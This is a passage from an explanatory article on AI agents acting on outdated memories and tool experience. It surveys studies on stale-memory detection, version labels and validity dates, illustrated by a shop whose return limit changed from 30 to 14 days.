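| Complete | Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 6.5 |
| Complete | Service returns what it stored | 79% | 4.6 |
| Incomplete | Nothing | 23% | 4.8 |
| Incomplete | Instruction beside the request to read the documentation | 25% | 5.1 |
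| Incomplete | Instruction to read back and correct the result | 69% | 10.6 |

Announcing the update barely helped. The instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation) made agents do worse, and the share of first attempts in the old form rose from 80% to 96%. Agents obeyed the instruction in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones. By then the old version's documentation was already in the conversation, which probably made agents more confident in that version.

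When the same instruction was placed beside the request, every agent followed it and it worked, but it didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. Reading back the result worked in both settings, but it took more than twice as many model calls as the same tasks took with valid experience.

When the documentation was complete, the instruction to read back the result worked even from the system prompt. This may be because an agent may skip rereading documentation it has already read, but it can't have checked a new event in advance.

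Precautions also add work when nothing has changed. With valid experience, the instruction to read the documentation raised the average number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and used 40% more input tokens. If the tool had changed in one task out of 20, a hypothetical rate, the instruction would prevent about 27 failures per 1,000 tasks and add roughly 600 calls, or a little over 20 calls per failure prevented. That seems worthwhile if a failure means a meeting nobody attends, but less so if the user would notice and correct the mistake at once.

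### How written histories hide the problem

Researchers often write an agent's past experience themselves instead of letting the agent gain it. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks, using outdated experience. When the agent had done the earlier task itself, 46% of runs succeeded. When the researchers wrote the earlier task and had the agent read back the stored result in it, 88% succeeded. The agents copied this check along with the call, reading back their results in 84% of runs instead of 30%. When the written history left out the check, 58% of runs succeeded.

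An experiment that used the first kind of history would have found only about a fifth of the damage. The shop could take advantage of the same habit by storing cases in which an employee counts the days and compares them with the current limit before replying, because the assistant might copy that step too.

### How far do these results reach?

The services were small and synthetic, each pair of versions differed in one detail, and the tasks were short. The researchers used a simple agent program with no planning or checking steps. They did not test any GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the results for Qwen suggest that a model that routinely checks its work may avoid most of the harm.

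The services also accepted outdated requests without returning an error. Rejecting unknown fields would have alerted the agent to its mistake, although the researchers didn't test this. They cite *SilentProbe* (2026), which tested commercial services and found that four of five endpoints ignored an undeclared parameter without an error. Five endpoints are too few to show how common this is. The shop's refund program would likewise pay for the kettle without an error, because it doesn't check the return limit.

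El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, tested stored memories across a real software update. Agents built up memories on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing code, and then used them on newer versions. The table shows how often the agents succeeded on 180 tasks on GitLab 18.

| System | Started fresh on GitLab 18 | Used memory from GitLab 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
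| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The old memories often referred to buttons by identifiers that the new version no longer used. However, the comparison doesn't show that old memories were worse than none, because agents that started fresh could build new memories as they worked, while the researchers reset the other agents to their old memories before every task. Some of the drop may have occurred because those agents couldn't keep what they learned.

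SKILL.nb, the researchers' own system, had the same handicap but didn't lose accuracy. It stores each procedure as a series of steps and carries out a step like this:

1. It tests whether the web page is in the state that the step expects.
2. It runs the stored code and tests whether the code had the intended effect.
3. If a test fails, it follows a written description of the step instead.
4. If that fails too, it works from the goal of the step alone.

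The system also keeps earlier versions of each procedure, and stops retrieving a procedure once it takes too much work to repair. On a harder set of tasks from several websites, removing the tests lowered the success rate from 38.4% to 32.6%. It also raised the share of regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work, from 3.3% to 18.6%.

These tests can detect a missing button, but the refund page would look the same after the return limit changed. The shop would need a test that compares the number of days with the current limit.

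### Recognising an outdated memory

A new button or field is visible somewhere, but other changes make a memory outdated without anyone saying so. In Chao, Bai and colleagues' *STALE* (2026), a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they have broken a leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each with three kinds of question. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A question with a false premise asks for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. A practical question asks for a commuting plan for the week and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

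| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.5% | 19.8% | 90.0% |
| False premise | 22.0% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Practical | 63.0% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Average | 55.2% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini was the best of the ordinary models, but it usually accepted a false premise even though it could answer the direct question. A customer might write, "Since you take things back for 30 days, where do I send my kettle?" An assistant that can state the new limit when asked directly could still answer as if the 30-day limit applied.

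When new information arrives, CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, compares it with related memories and marks outdated ones as stale. It then answers questions using only the active memories. This helped most on questions with false premises. It helped less on practical questions, where a much weaker model with CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini without it.

Some scenarios also require a bold guess. In one, the user says they have got used to life in Portland and later mentions finding a desert scorpion in their boot. To be marked correct, the model must conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could have been travelling, so a cautious model would lose marks for a defensible answer.

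Models can make mistakes even when the prompt contains both versions of a fact and explains which one counts. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the prompt contained the newest version of the fact and three unrelated statements. When the prompt contained both the old and newest versions and two unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

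In this test the old versions often matched what the models had learned in training. For instance, the old statement correctly credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Beaumarchais, and the new one credited it to Thomas Kyd. A return limit is whatever the shop sets, so models may be less likely to fall back on the old one.

### Checking the wrong memories

An agent with many memories can't check all of them, so it has to choose which ones to check. In Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits six short memories and can look up the sources of two. According to one memory, a discount lost customers and must not be used again. A later record withdraws the ban, but nobody has updated the memory. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount attractive.

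In three runs with six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents followed the outdated ban about 75% to 77% of the time. They rarely checked its source. In the first run, all 32 agents that checked the source followed the correction, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't.

With two checks, agents looked up the source of the ban 17% of the time, less than the 33% expected from picking at random. With four checks, they looked it up 89% of the time, compared with 67% at random. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory didn't measurably help.

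A one-sentence rule telling agents to prioritize memories that state a limit on one of the options worked much better. In a test where three memories stated limits, decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the outdated limit in this test applied to the most tempting option, so a rule about relevance also happened to lead agents to the outdated memory.

The shop's situation differs in two ways. Its limit became stricter, so following an old case makes the assistant too generous, whereas Nakayashiki's agents were too cautious. The toaster case also doesn't state a limit, so a rule that looks for stated limits would miss it.

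### Expiry dates and version labels

If the store records when each rule applied, the search can exclude outdated material from the prompt. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a system that stores facts such as "the service runs on port 8000" with a start date, an end date and a link to any replacement. When a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system closes the old entry and stops retrieving it.

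Similarity scores can't distinguish statements that contradict a fact from statements that restate it. In Yadav's test, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, and restatements had 0.80.

When a small model with ordinary retrieval had to answer, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the test. MemStrata reduced this to between 0% and 3%. Yadav's company develops MemStrata. Each test had only 20 to 30 short scenarios built from templates. The tests also removed from the text every sign of which fact was newer, so they don't show how well a model would do if the retrieved facts had dates.

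Labels also help with longer documents. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) used version numbers to filter passages from software documentation. It correctly answered all 20 questions about a specific version, while plain retrieval got 55% right. Those questions named the version, but the shop's customers won't name the edition of the returns policy that applies to them.

All these systems depend on someone or something noticing the change. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) points out that a system must recognise a revision, attach it to the right entry and put the entries in the right order. *TRACE* (2026) distinguishes explicit changes, such as a replacement or an end date, from implicit ones, such as a new destination that makes an old train recommendation useless. A store can handle explicit changes by following its records, but implicit ones require reasoning about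 what each entry depends on.

### What should the shop do with its 30-day cases?

MemStrata's method would replace the statement "the return limit is 30 days" but leave the toaster case in place, because "we accepted a toaster on day 21" has a different subject and is still true. The shop therefore has to link each case to the rule behind it. When the rule changes, it can find the affected cases and decide each one again from the facts:

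| Old case | Reply under the 30-day limit | Decision under the 14-day limit | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender, day 9 | Accepted | Accept | Keep |
| Toaster, day 21 | Accepted | Refuse | Stop retrieving |
| Lamp, day 40 | Refused as over 30 days | Refuse | Correct the reason |

Only decisions about returns between days 15 and 30 change, so putting an expiry date on every old case would discard many that are still useful. The decision in the lamp case stays the same, but the case still needs attention because the assistant could copy the old limit from the case's explanation.

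The date of the change matters too. Suppose the shop introduced the 14-day limit on 1 March and promised to honour the old limit for earlier purchases. A customer who bought a kettle on 25 February and writes on 17 March is also on day 20, but the shop should accept this return. The search should therefore match cases to the rule that covers the purchase, even if a newer rule exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing both the period when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. The shop could then tell whether an employee applied the wrong limit by mistake or answered before anyone had entered the new one.

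A label that appears only as text in the prompt is a weak safeguard. Xu and colleagues found that adding a version number to the memory file reduced the loss from outdated experience only from 27 to 20 percentage points. The shop should use the label to filter the search, state the applicable limit beside the customer's message, and have a program check the day count before the reply is sent.

These measures still miss changes that nobody connects to the old cases. If the shop closes the branch where customers returned items, a stored reply that sends someone there can still have the correct limit and a current label. Someone has to think to search the stored cases for that address.
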